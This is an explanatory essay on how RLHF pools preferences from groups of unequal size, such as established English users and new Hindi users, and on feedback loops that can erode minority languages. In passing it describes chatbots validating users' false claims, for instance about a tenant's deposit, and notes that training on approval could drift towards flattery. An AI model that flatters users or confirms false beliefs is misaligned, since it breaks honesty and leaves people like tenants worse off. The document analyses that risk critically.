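Everyday users have more at stake than the other two groups. Asha needs her deposit back, while an annotator who reads her question doesn't need the answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people might have judged replies to their own questions differently. But having a stake can also make people worse judges, which may be why Chatbot Arena's voters rewarded replies for validating some false claims more than Community Alignment's annotators did.

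A larger source of data isn't necessarily better. A few hundred well-chosen comparisons could show whether people in Lucknow prefer formal or mixed Hindi, while a million thumbs-up ratings of formal Hindi could not, because they include no comparison with mixed Hindi. People's everyday messages might also show what else they need from a chatbot, which those comparisons would not.

A developer could use each source for what it does best. Follow-up messages in Hindi chats would show which kinds of reply people ask for and don't get. Hindi speakers could then write examples of those replies, and a paid panel that included older people, women and people who don't speak English could compare the examples with the chatbot's usual answers. The panel would need instructions in Hindi and an audio version for members who cannot read.

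## How training combines groups of unequal size

A developer who has collected preferences from several groups still has to combine them. Suppose a chatbot's established users write in English and supply 80% of the comparisons between replies, while new users write in Hindi and supply the other 20%. Everyone compares style A, which is long and formal, with style B, which is short and plain. Established users choose A 70% of the time, and new users choose B 90% of the time. For simplicity, assume this means that 70% of established users always prefer A and 90% of new users always prefer B.

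### One reward for everyone

A reward model that ignores language learns only from the pooled comparisons, and A wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 58% of them. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, this corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.32. If the model used both styles equally often before training and β is 0.1, it uses A about 96% of the time after training. Established users then get the style they prefer 68% of the time, and new users get theirs only 13% of the time.

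The picture changes as the new users' share of the comparisons grows:

| New users' share of comparisons | A's share of the vote | How often the model uses A | Established users get their preferred style | New users get their preferred style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 58% | 96% | 68% | 13% |
| 30% | 52% | 69% | 58% | 35% |
| 40% | 46% | 17% | 37% | 77% |
| 50% | 40% | 2% | 31% | 89% |

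B overtakes A once new users supply more than a third of the comparisons. Established users' preference for A is 20 points from an even split and new users' preference for B is 40 points from it, so each comparison from a new user shifts the average twice as much as one from an established user. When new users supply 40% of the comparisons, B is preferred overall even though they are still the smaller group.

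Training on equal numbers of comparisons from each group doesn't make the model more diverse. The model uses B 98% of the time, although 40% of the votes are for A.

### A reward that depends on language

The reward model could instead learn separate preferences for English and Hindi prompts. English writers would then nearly always get A, which suits 70% of them, and Hindi writers would get B, which suits 90%. The share of replies in each user's preferred style would rise from 57% to 74% overall.

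But this works only if the groups write in different languages. Many new users may write in English, as most of the students in Curaçao and Aruba did. Suppose half of them do. That half supplies 10 of every 90 English comparisons, and A wins 63% of those 90. The new users who write in English therefore get A almost every time, although 90% of them prefer B. Among all new users, the share of replies in the style the user prefers falls from 90% to 50%. The model also has half as many comparisons from which to learn the Hindi preference.

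Code-switching has a similar effect. If software labels Asha's mixed Hindi as English, her preference for plain replies is grouped with the preferences of English writers, who outnumber her, and she gets their style. Mismatching the languages of prompts and replies could also do damage. *CroCo* (2026) compares three versions of a preference dataset in seven languages. Results were worse in six of the seven when the prompt was in the language of the rejected reply instead of the preferred one, with a loss of up to 4.7 points in French. That test used whole replies in another language, so it is only indirect evidence about mixing within a sentence.

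Cross-lingual transfer weakens the separation further. As a rough illustration, suppose the reward model's gap for Hindi prompts is a weighted average of what it learned from each group:

gap in Hindi = t × 0.85 + (1 − t) × (−2.20)

Here 0.85 is the gap in favour of A that fits the English votes, −2.20 is the gap that fits the Hindi votes, and t is the strength of transfer from English. Hindi writers get B as long as t is below 0.72. The threshold is this high because they prefer B so strongly. If only 60% of them preferred B, their gap would be −0.41, and they would get A once t exceeded 0.32.

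Transfer between languages is probably less consistent than this in practice. *Relic* (2025) cites evidence that reward models trained on English preferences often work in other languages, but finds that models trained on high-resource languages are often unreliable in low-resource Indian ones. *mR3* (2025) reports that a family of reward models trained only on English did best on an English test and fell behind on multilingual ones. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) finds that accuracy on cultural questions also varied a lot between languages, and attributes this to gaps in the training data. A reward model could therefore misjudge replies to Hindi prompts either by applying preferences learned from English or by scoring more or less at random.

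Training in a language seems to help most where transfer from other languages is weak. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) studies a reinforcement-learning method for improving reasoning and finds that much of the gain from training in one language carries over to others. Transfer was less effective for Swahili and Telugu, which benefited more from training data in the language itself. English was often not the best source of transfer. For two of the models, training in Bengali transferred best to Chinese. These results concern reasoning, and training on people's preferences among replies may transfer differently.

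### What the pooled scores rank

With two replies, pooling amounts to a majority vote. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that with three or more, a reward model trained without information about who made each choice ranks replies by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that a reply wins against the others. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, give this as an example of developers adopting a voting rule without meaning to.

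The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair of replies, and a reward model that can give any reply any score. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. With a small penalty on large scores, this problem has exactly one solution. Leaving out that penalty, which doesn't change the argument, the solution satisfies the following equation for every reply a:

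sum over b of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))) = sum over b of P(a preferred to b)

The left side is the total of the win rates that the scores predict for a, and the right side is the total of its actual win rates. If one reply has a higher score than another, its predicted win rate is higher against every opponent, so its total is higher too. The scores must therefore rank the replies in the same order as the Borda counts do.

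A reply that nobody ranks first can therefore change which reply wins. If style C, which is short but rude, is added to the original 80/20 split, the 58% who prefer A might rank the styles A, B, C, and the 42% who prefer B might rank them B, C, A. A then beats each of the others in 58% of comparisons, so its Borda count is 58%. B beats A in 42% of comparisons and C in 100%, so its Borda count is 71%. B now has the highest score, and with β = 0.1 the model uses it 98% of the time, although nobody's preference between A and B has changed.

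In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) use a similar example with five voters and three colours to argue against standard RLHF. They prefer maximal lotteries, a rule that picks the mixture of replies that no other mixture beats on average. If one reply wins a majority of comparisons against every other reply, the rule always chooses it. Here that reply is A, whether or not C is an option. This rule is more predictable, but it would leave the new users with a style that 90% of them dislike.

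Votes also don't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from well-off families and would rather not read about grants for poor students. Training on the applicants' feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This benefits the majority slightly but deprives poorer students of information they need to pay for college.

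The same could happen with A and B. Suppose that most people lose 1 point when they get the wrong style, but the new users who prefer B lose 5, perhaps because they can't follow formal Hindi. Per 100 users, the total loss is 24 × 1 + 18 × 5 = 114 points if the model always uses A, and 58 if it always uses B. B would do less harm overall, but A wins the vote. B does less harm whenever those new users lose more than about 1.9 times as much as everyone else.

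Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from pooled comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, standard reward estimation gives less weight to users with strong preferences. A person who would choose one reply over another 95% of the time will usually cast the same vote as someone who would choose it 99.9% of the time. The ranking learned from pooled comparisons does match the ranking by average benefit in some cases, for instance when people's tastes vary randomly around the average in the same way for every reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving more weight to extreme preferences can also be dangerous, since the people who care most may want something harmful.

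### How much benefit pooling can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any model could achieve to the average benefit the trained model achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users could get, on average, as little as half of the possible benefit.

They assume that each user values every reply at between 0 and 1 and makes noisy choices that follow that user's own Bradley–Terry rule. A number k says how reliably people choose the reply they value more. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but it is unrelated to the β in RLHF.) If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

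D = (k / 2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

D is 1.08 for k = 1, 2.5 for k = 5 and 5.0 for k = 10. It grows because, when people choose almost without error, someone who slightly prefers a reply votes for it as consistently as someone who desperately needs it, so their votes reveal less about how strong each preference is.

An example with k = 5 shows where the loss comes from. Suppose that about 9% of users value one special reply at 1 and all others at 0, while the rest value the special reply at 0 and every other reply at 0.04. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel out, so every comparison is a 50–50 split. The special reply has an average value of 0.09, about 2.5 times that of any other, but a developer can't identify it from the votes and, if there are many replies, can only guess. A small language community that badly needs one kind of reply could be in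 the same position as the 9%.

Nash learning, a training method that approximates maximal lotteries, achieves the best possible guarantee. The argument rests on two straight lines that bound the S-shaped curve of the Bradley–Terry rule. For any two replies x and y, they give

P(x preferred to y) − 1/2 ≤ k × (L × value of x − m × value of y)

where L is 1/4, m is (1 − exp(−k)) / (2k(1 + exp(−k))), and the values and the win rate are averages over all users. The Nash-trained model wins at least half of its comparisons against any other allowed model, including the one with the highest average value. The left side is then at least 0, so L × value of the Nash model must be at least m × value of the best model. The ratio of the two values is at most L / m, which equals D.

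Without a penalty for moving away from the old model, RLHF has a distortion of at most D squared, or 6.4 for k = 5. With the penalty, Gölz and colleagues found cases in which the distortion grows exponentially with k. In these cases, people mostly compare replies with one that the penalty keeps the model from using, so the scores are a poor guide to the replies it can use.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced this exponential loss to the mismatch between the replies people compare and those the old model tends to write. If the two match, a version of RLHF with capped rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. A developer who trains a new model on comparisons from an old model's chats could have such a mismatch. It might be larger in Hindi if the old model's Hindi was much worse, but nobody seems to have measured this.

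In any case, low distortion doesn't protect the smaller group. In the original example, suppose everyone values their preferred style at 1 and the other at 0. Always using A gives an average value of 0.58, the highest any single policy can achieve, and the trained model gives 0.574. Its distortion is therefore 1.01, where 1 is perfect, even though new users get the style they prefer only 13% of the time.

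### Giving each preference its share

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose that a model should give each reply roughly in proportion to the number of people who like it best. They note that in a near tie, both RLHF without a penalty and Nash learning always choose the reply with slightly more support, so a tiny change in the votes can completely reverse the result.

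Their method first finds each reply's lowest win rate against any other reply. Anyone who ranks a reply first would choose it in every comparison, so the share of people who rank it first can't be higher than this rate. The model then gives each reply with a probability proportional to its lowest win rate. With only A and B, the probabilities are 58% and 42%. Adding C doesn't change them, because C loses every comparison with B and so has a lowest win rate of 0.

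| Method | With A and B only | After adding C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled reward, β = 0.1 | A 96%, B 4% | A 2%, B 98% |
| Maximal lottery | A 100% | A 100% |
| Proportional method | A 58%, B 42% | A 58%, B 42% |

Kim and colleagues assume that each person ranks all the replies without ties. They prove that their method never makes a reply less likely because people rank it higher, and that it limits how much influence a group can gain by misreporting. But pairwise votes don't reveal exactly how many people rank each reply first, so no method based on these votes can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its fair share when there are M replies (a fifth for ten replies). Such a method also can't guarantee every group some share and still always choose a reply that beats all others by majority.

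In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional method's choices beat a random film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF. But the proportional method gave every group's favourite at least 49% of its fair share on average, while RLHF gave at least one favourite no chance of being chosen. The gain was less clear with a small language model. When GPT-4.1 supplied preferences for different levels of expertise, the worst-served group got 14% of its fair share under the proportional method and 13% under direct preference optimisation.

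For a chatbot, the bigger problem is that the method picks the style of each reply at random. Asha would get a plain reply 42% of the time and a formal one 58%, regardless of which she wants. New users as a whole would get their preferred style 44% of the time, up from 13%, but established users would get theirs only 53% of the time, down from 68%. These percentages also depend on the comparisons people supply, so a community that rarely rates replies would still have little influence.

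### Reweighting the comparisons

A developer can correct for that by giving some people's comparisons more weight. Suppose new users supply 20% of the comparisons but are 40% of the chatbot's users. If the developer weights each group by its share of users, the 40% row of the first table applies, and the model uses B 83% of the time. If the two languages get equal weight, the model uses B 98% of the time. Choosing the weights is more than a technical adjustment because it decides which group's preference wins.

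Several ways of weighting groups are defensible. Weighting by users favours people who already have access, while weighting by speakers includes people who may never use the chatbot. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes a representative pool of annotators, which roughly matches the population, from a diverse one, which contains a wide range of relevant differences. Diversity can justify giving a small minority more influence than its numbers would, so speakers of Zarma, who would have almost no say in a representative global pool, could have some in a diverse one.

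Sana, Wu and Wells (*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, 2026) tested reweighting on PRISM, the dataset of ratings by people born in 75 countries. They used the method that selects citizens' assemblies to calculate each of 1,394 raters' chance of sitting on a panel matching US adults in age, ethnicity, religion and four other attributes. They trained one Llama model on all the ratings, another with each rater weighted by that probability, and a third on only the ratings from one panel of 145 people. GPT-5.2 then ranked the models' answers by how well they followed 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write.

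The reweighted model beat the unweighted one 52% of the time, while the panel's model beat the unweighted one 62% of the time with a tenth of the data. This gap is puzzling, because the researchers proved that reweighting has the same training objective as an average over many panels. They drew only one panel, so its better result may have been luck. The panel matched American demographics but had only 56 members, drawn from PRISM's US sample. The experiment provides modest evidence that reweighting moves a model towards a chosen public, and little evidence about language.

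Reweighting also can't add information that the sample lacks. Matching the Chatbot Arena sample to internet users' languages would mean counting its single Hindi conversation about 29 times. If 60% of Hindi speakers prefer B, even a random sample of 20 has a 13% chance of favouring A and a 12% chance of a tie. If the sample favoured A, a large weight would turn that sampling accident into the model's normal behaviour in Hindi. Chat logs also rarely record the age, education or religion that Sana and colleagues used.

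### Separate groups and personal models

Another approach is to stop looking for one policy that suits everyone. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) compares each group's benefit with the most that any single policy could give that group. In the example, the pooled model has a distortion of 1.01 for all users together but 6.9 for new users, who could get their preferred style 90% of the time under a different policy.

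If the groups don't overlap, a developer can train on each one separately. But Asha writes in Hindi, is young and mixes languages, so she belongs to several groups at once. Ten groups can overlap in up to 1,024 combinations, most of them with very little data. Brodkey and colleagues' method keeps one set of probabilities per group, blends those of all the groups a person belongs to, and updates them after each comparison. They prove that, with enough data, it matches the best possible distortion guarantee in every group at once. The error depends on the total number of comparisons multiplied by the group's share of users, so a group with 2% of users needs ten times as many total comparisons as one with 20% to reach the same error.

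One test of the method used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with people divided into groups such as parents, experts and those who work from home. Average distortion in the worst-served group, where lower is better, was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which treats everyone alike, and 1.12 for serving coffees at random. Training on the whole population had raised the average benefit but lowered it for several groups, so the worst-served group would have been better off with no training. The new Hindi writers are in a similar position, although choosing between four coffees is much simpler than writing a reply.

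Personalisation extends this to individual users. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that someone whose preferences on formality, detail and communication style are all in the minority gets a model that is wrong for them on all three. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes several remedies, including giving the model a numerical profile of each user, merging specialist models, and maximising the reward of the worst-off group. The table applies some of these ideas to the original example.

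| Method | Established users get their preferred style | New users get their preferred style | All users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled reward, β = 0.1 | 68% | 13% | 57% |
| Proportional method | 53% | 44% | 51% |
| One policy that maximises the worse-off group's rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Separate rewards, half of new users write in English | 70% | 50% | 66% |
| Separate rewards, all new users write in Hindi | 70% | 90% | 74% |
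| Perfect personalisation | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A single policy can help new users only by serving established users worse. Methods that tell people apart can help both groups, even when language is an imperfect clue. But most people give too little feedback for perfect personalisation. At the rate Meta AI's users leave hearts, someone who sends a few messages a week might go years between hearts. Follow-up messages are more common, and a request such as Asha's for simpler language may be more useful than many ratings. A setting for short or formal replies would be even simpler and would avoid guessing from a stored profile.

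Personalisation also can't provide replies that the starting model hardly ever writes. According to *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation*, the starting model tends to overfit to majority behaviour, and the penalty for moving away from that model during training can preserve the bias.

Developers may also want to find disagreements before they know which groups exist. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each reply a range of scores, and tested them on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On the combined data, with no labels showing which quality each annotator had judged, one version attributed 53% of the variation in scores to the replies themselves, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone. A similar drop after adding Hindi comparisons would suggest that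 people disagree, though it could also mean that the reward model handles Hindi poorly.

### Preferences that should not decide the reply

So far, the example has assumed that every preference is worth satisfying. Now suppose the votes are the same, but A corrects a false belief and B confirms it, as the chatbot did when Asha claimed double her deposit. Pooling gives new users a correction 96% of the time, while separate rewards give them false reassurance almost every time. Separate rewards would leave these users far better off by the table's measure, but more likely to lose money in disputes with their landlords.

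*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that pairwise choices don't show why someone prefers a response or how strongly, and don't let people separate what they personally like from what they think is good for the public. For example, Asha might enjoy hearing that she is right and still want chatbots to tell tenants the truth, but her choice between two responses wouldn't show which preference it reflected.

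One way to find out is to ask people later. *RLHS* (2025) argues that immediate feedback rewards answers that sound good, because evaluators have to predict the outcome and the answer itself can influence their prediction. Its method uses an AI model to simulate the outcome before collecting feedback. Models trained this way served users' underlying interests better than models trained on immediate feedback. An evaluator who saw Asha's claim fail would probably rate the false reassurance lower, but the simulation would have to get Indian tenancy law right, which the original chatbot had failed to do.

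A developer could also let each group's feedback determine length, formality and the mix of languages, while checking facts the same way for everyone. This would protect Hindi writers from a reward that favours false agreement in Hindi. But style and substance aren't always easy to separate. Affirming the user before correcting them worked best with Chinese speakers, for example, but might look like flattery to a reviewer in California. Whoever decides what counts as style therefore needs to know how speakers of each language disagree with one another, which is hard to learn from votes between two finished replies.

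## Models of repeated retraining

The calculations above assume a fixed set of users and messages and a single round of training. In a running service, a model's behaviour affects who keeps using it and what they write, and the next model may learn from those messages. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a feedback loop. Such a loop can reinforce a pattern or cancel it, as when a prediction that a patient will return to hospital prompts extra care that keeps the patient at home. If a chatbot's stiff Hindi drove people away, the next model would have less Hindi to learn from, but if users stayed and complained, it might improve.

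Most of the evidence on such loops comes from mathematics and simulations, which often run several kinds of loss together:

| What shrinks | How it could happen without the others |
| --- | --- |
| Users | Burmese writers give up on the chatbot, but those who remain write and think as before |
| Linguistic variety | People in Lucknow pick up the chatbot's formal Hindi but still disagree about rent control |
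| Opinions | People keep their own ways of writing but come to share the chatbot's view of rent control |

### Users who leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied services that work badly for some of their users, such as speech recognisers that struggle with minority accents. Developers usually train a model to minimise its average error, so a small group counts for little. If its members then leave, the next model has even less of their data. For each group,

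users next month = users this month × share who stay + new arrivals

and the share who stay falls as the group's error rises.

Suppose 4 people from an established group and 6 from a new group arrive each month, and each month 95% of the established group's users and 80% of the new group's users stay. Each group stops growing when departures match arrivals, which happens at 4 / 0.05 = 80 users for the established group and 6 / 0.20 = 30 for the new group. The new group is then only 27% of users, although it is 60% of arrivals. If both groups stayed at the same rate, it would be 60% of users.

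Overall retention barely reflects losses in the new group. Across all users, 91% stay each month. If the new group's retention fell from 80% to 60%, the group would shrink by half, to 15 people, but overall retention would fall only to 89%.

So far, the recorded trend runs the other way. OpenAI reports that Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have had the largest percentage increases in their share of ChatGPT's users. But a badly served group can also grow for a long time. Suppose the service already has its 80 established users when the new group starts to arrive:

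| Months since the first arrivals | New group's share if 80% stay | New group's share if 95% stay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7% | 7% |
| 3 | 15% | 18% |
| 12 | 26% | 41% |
| Eventually | 27% | 60% |

The two cases look much alike for the first few months. Telling them apart would require data on how many users of each language join and leave, but OpenAI's figures count active users. The count for Burmese would also fall if a Burmese speaker switched to English and kept using ChatGPT.

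Hashimoto and colleagues also proved that a model can start out fair and become unfair. In one of their examples, half of the users want an answer of −1 and half want 1. One could think of −1 as a short, plain answer and 1 as a long, formal one. The model gives the average of what its current users want. When the model answers 0, both groups are equally dissatisfied, and 37% of each stay.

Now suppose the second group happens to make up 51% of users. The average moves slightly towards them, so 38% of them stay, compared with 35% of the first group. If equal numbers of new users join each group, the second group's share rises to 51.1% in the next round and keeps rising. Eventually nearly everyone in the second group stays each month, but only about 2% of the first group does.

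This happens only if users react strongly enough to small differences and if serving one group better means serving the other worse. The second condition may often fail for languages, because training in English can improve replies in Hindi through cross-lingual transfer. It is more likely to hold when the groups want opposite things from a model that treats them alike.

As a remedy, Hashimoto and colleagues propose giving extra weight to the examples that the model handles worst. This doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group, which would help with users like Asha, because software may mislabel her language. They tested the idea on an autocomplete program. Paid workers used the program to retype tweets in African-American English or Standard American English, then said whether they would keep using it. The researchers collected 1,000 responses and used them to simulate later rounds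 of training.

For African-American English, retention was 70% with ordinary training and 85% with the new method, while retention for the other group fell only slightly. If those rates lasted, the minority group would end up twice as large as under ordinary training. But the workers were copying other people's tweets, and they only said whether they would stop using the program, which is different from actually leaving it. The method can also treat hostile or garbled data as a badly served group, because the model does badly on both.

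### Opinions that feed on themselves

People who keep using a chatbot may change their minds. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies whether chatbots could entrench false beliefs by learning opinions from users and repeating them back. In its mathematical model, each person estimates an unknown quantity from repeated noisy measurements. A chatbot combines everyone's beliefs and tells each person the result. People treat its answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it, so they count their own beliefs twice and become too confident. The chatbot then learns from these overconfident beliefs.

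The outcome depends on how much a belief grows on one trip round the loop:

growth = number of users × chatbot's trust in each user × each user's trust in the chatbot

If growth is 0.5, a measurement's total weight is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which never exceeds 2, so new measurements eventually correct any early error. If growth is 1.1, the same sum reaches about 64 after 20 trips, while a new measurement has a weight of 1, so early errors grow faster than new measurements can correct them. Qiu and colleagues proved that everyone reaches the truth if growth is at most 1 and nobody does otherwise.

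With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to cross the threshold. A service with a billion users still might not cross it, because people and models give each individual less weight as a group grows. The proof also rules out only an exactly correct result, so the error could be small.

The model assumes that all users join at the start. If people from a new market joined later, the loop would already have amplified the first users' errors, and the newcomers' evidence might have very little effect. Qiu and colleagues did not analyse that case, but it is the most important one for languages whose speakers have only recently started using chatbots.

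In further simulations, GPT-4.1 nano played both 100 people and the chatbot they consulted. The people began with opinions from Reddit on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. On every topic, their opinions ended up bunched near one extreme. But one model played everyone, and the simulated people received no new evidence about the topic, so real people would probably converge less readily.

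#### The drop in WildChat

For evidence from real users, Qiu and colleagues turned to WildChat. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with similar concepts on the same branch. They then took random pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest branch that contained both:

diversity = 1 − log(average of tree size / branch size) / log(tree size)

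Diversity is scored from 0 for identical concepts to 1 for unrelated ones. In a tree of a million concepts, the score would be 0.5 if every pair shared a branch of 1,000 concepts. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

| Question | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Did diversity fall over time? | It fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 |
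| Did the trend turn downwards when the site switched to a new version? | Yes at all three switches, though other measures gave unclear results for one of them |
| Did diversity fall for the same heavy users after a switch? | It fell on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant |

Qiu and colleagues call this partial support. The trend for GPT-3.5 contradicts the hypothesis, the results for individual users are mostly weak, and the researchers say they don't know why the drops occurred. Something else may have changed around the same dates, such as the mix of people using the site or their tasks. Following the same users addresses part of this problem, but that analysis also provides the weakest evidence.

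A new version could also narrow the range of what people write without having been trained on users' conversations. For instance, it might answer more fully, so that people ask fewer side questions. The analysis can't rule this out because nobody outside OpenAI knows which conversations each version was trained on. WildChat used OpenAI's API, and OpenAI doesn't train on API traffic by default, so any feedback loop would have to come from similar people using ChatGPT itself.

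A drop in this measure also does not mean that people agree more. A thousand people all arguing about abortion would score low on diversity of concepts even if they disagreed bitterly. The study controlled for language but did not test each language separately, so it does not show whether people writing in Russian or Chinese followed the same pattern as those writing in English.

#### Separate chatbots for separate groups

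Opinions could also drift apart if people with different views choose different chatbots. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback. One model in each pair got 90% of its feedback from Democrats and the other 90% from Republicans. Depending on the type of model, the two models in a pair then gave different answers to 12% to 41% of new survey questions that strongly divide the parties. Some of these differences may be random variation between training runs, but the average difference was in the expected political direction in every run.

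When Törnberg and colleagues gradually replaced each model's own audience with the whole population in a smaller experiment, the share of questions with different answers fell from 31.9% to 3.8%. They chose the 90/10 split as a stress test, and they used only a simulation to study the full loop, in which users also react to the changed models.

Something similar could happen if many Hindi speakers moved to an Indian chatbot that learned from them. More opinions would survive across the two services together than within either one. Pooling the feedback would keep the services alike, but the smaller group could be outvoted, as in the earlier 80/20 example.

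### Writing styles that converge

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, studied writing style separately from opinions. In their model, each person has a preferred style but moves part of the way towards the chatbot's:

eventual style = (1 − c) × preferred style + c × chatbot's style

Here c measures how much people conform. Suppose established users choose the formal version of a word 90% of the time, new users choose it 20% of the time, and c is 0.5 for everyone. Established users supply 80% of the text the chatbot learns from.

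| Chatbot | Established users' formal choices | New users' formal choices | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90% | 20% | 70 points |
| Shared and fixed at 90% formal | 90% | 55% | 35 points |
| Shared and retrained on everyone's writing | 83% | 48% | 35 points |
| Half personalised | 85% | 39% | 47 points |
| Fully personalised | 90% | 20% | 70 points |

Retraining moves the shared chatbot to the average of what people prefer, which is 76% formal. This brings it closer to the new users, but the two groups end up as alike as they would with a fixed chatbot. That average also depends on whose text gets into the training data. If filters cut the new users' weight from 20% to 5%, those users would choose the formal word 53% of the time instead of 48%.

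Personalisation keeps the groups further apart because each person's chatbot learns partly from that person. If p is the share of learning that comes from the chatbot's own user, the remaining gap is the original gap multiplied by (1 − c) / (1 − pc). In a simulation with 100 invented writers, Thejaswi and colleagues found that diversity roughly tripled, from 0.057 to 0.171, as p rose from 0 to 1.

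People may also conform more than is good for the group. Someone who adopts the chatbot's style gains clarity or polish but makes everyone else's writing a little less distinctive. In one version of the model, people choose how far to conform. If writing in the standard style has a weight of 3, and keeping one's own style and differing from others each have a weight of 1, people go 67% of the way to the chatbot's style, although 50% would be best for the group.

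None of these numbers comes from real writers. The model also assumes people's preferred styles never change. But a child who learns to write Hindi with a chatbot may come to prefer the chatbot's Hindi, and personalisation would then preserve that preference.

Personalisation could also preserve a user's style while reinforcing their false beliefs. Qiu and colleagues argue that it would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones, and in their model even a single user and a chatbot can lock in a false belief if they trust each other enough. A personal chatbot might, for example, let Asha keep her mixture of Hindi and English while making her more certain that her landlord owes her double the deposit.

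### Whether chats count as fresh data

New human text can stop a loop from drifting. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proved that even a modest supply is enough under certain conditions. Each new model trains on a mixture of real text and text from the previous model, and learns the mixture perfectly. For any given context, its error is how far its next-word probabilities are from those in the real text, and

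error after n rounds = starting error × (generated share)ⁿ

With 10% real text, 35% of the error remains after 10 rounds and 12% after 20. The generated text only repeats what the model already does, so the error shrinks because the real text moves the model in the same direction every round. Without any real text, this idealised model would not change.

Progress is much slower if the developer keeps all the old generated text. With 10% real text in each new batch, halving the remaining error eventually takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. In practice, the error may hardly shrink.

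A chatbot's replies are clearly generated text. The user's messages are harder to classify, because Hardt assumes that real text doesn't depend on the model. Asha's first question probably shows how she normally writes. Her later messages respond to the chatbot's words and may borrow them. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research suggesting that users can come to write more like the models. Some people also paste in text that a chatbot wrote.

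If users borrowed some of their wording from the chatbot, the error would still shrink, but more slowly. For example, if users wrote 20% of the words in a log and none of their text depended on the chatbot, 11% of the error would remain after 10 rounds of retraining. If half of their text echoed the chatbot, only 10% of the log would count as real text, and 35% of the error would remain.

A message can also be more useful because it depends on what the model did. The Curaçao student's demand for Papiamentu was in English, but it was a response to the chatbot's mistake, so it was good evidence of what the chatbot should have done.

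Missing topics are a bigger problem for under-represented languages. Hardt's proof requires every relevant context to stay in the data. If Burmese speakers stop asking legal questions in Burmese because the answers are bad, no real text improves the model's legal answers, however much Burmese small talk the log contains. The proof also doesn't cover people who never use the chatbot.

A stable signal can still be a bad one. If people tend to approve of agreement whatever the model does, that tendency is stable too, so repeated training on their approval could converge on flattery.

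#### The case for worrying about small languages

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic. They argue in *Position* that model collapse, in which training on generated text makes models worse or less varied, would harm communities with little data most. A given amount of generated text makes up a larger share of a smaller collection. If a developer added 30 billion generated tokens to each of the two collections that Roy and Roy compared, the generated tokens would make up half of the Bengali text but 1.5% of the English.

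Rare words and dialects are usually the first to disappear, and much of what people write in a small language may already be rare in the data. Jarvis and colleagues add that software for removing generated text could discard unusual but genuine writing, such as code-switching, and keep the generated text. They also cite theoretical work in which extra data helps less once some of it is generated. In one calculation, cutting error tenfold took ten times as much data when all of it was real, but a hundred times as much when 10% was generated.

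This is compatible with Hardt's proof, which assumes that each model learns its data perfectly and concerns the end point of repeated training. Real developers have a limited amount of Burmese text and train only a few generations of a model, so they might never get close to that end point. Jarvis and colleagues present an argument and do not measure collapse in any particular language.

*Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (2026) reports that when a model trains on its own text, surface markers become more common while deeper sentence structure disappears. A model's Hindi could therefore keep its familiar colloquial words while its sentences become more alike, and simple vocabulary counts might miss this damage.

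### How a language could lose or gain ground

Hakka, a Chinese language spoken by a minority in Taiwan, was losing speakers long before chatbots appeared. Chang (2026), in *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, cites national surveys that linked the decline to television, marriages between Hakka speakers and others, and migration from Hakka areas. Chang asks whether AI could speed up this decline or help reverse it. The paper offers eight propositions for researchers to test, but no estimates. The table draws on the paper's main conditions.

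| Hakka could lose ground if | Hakka could gain ground if |
| --- | --- |
| Tasks take more effort in Hakka than in Mandarin or English | People can complete everyday tasks in Hakka, including by voice |
| The chatbot turns local varieties into one standard form | The chatbot keeps a person's own variety unless they ask for another |
| Generated text fills lessons and later training data | Speakers keep producing new recordings and writing |
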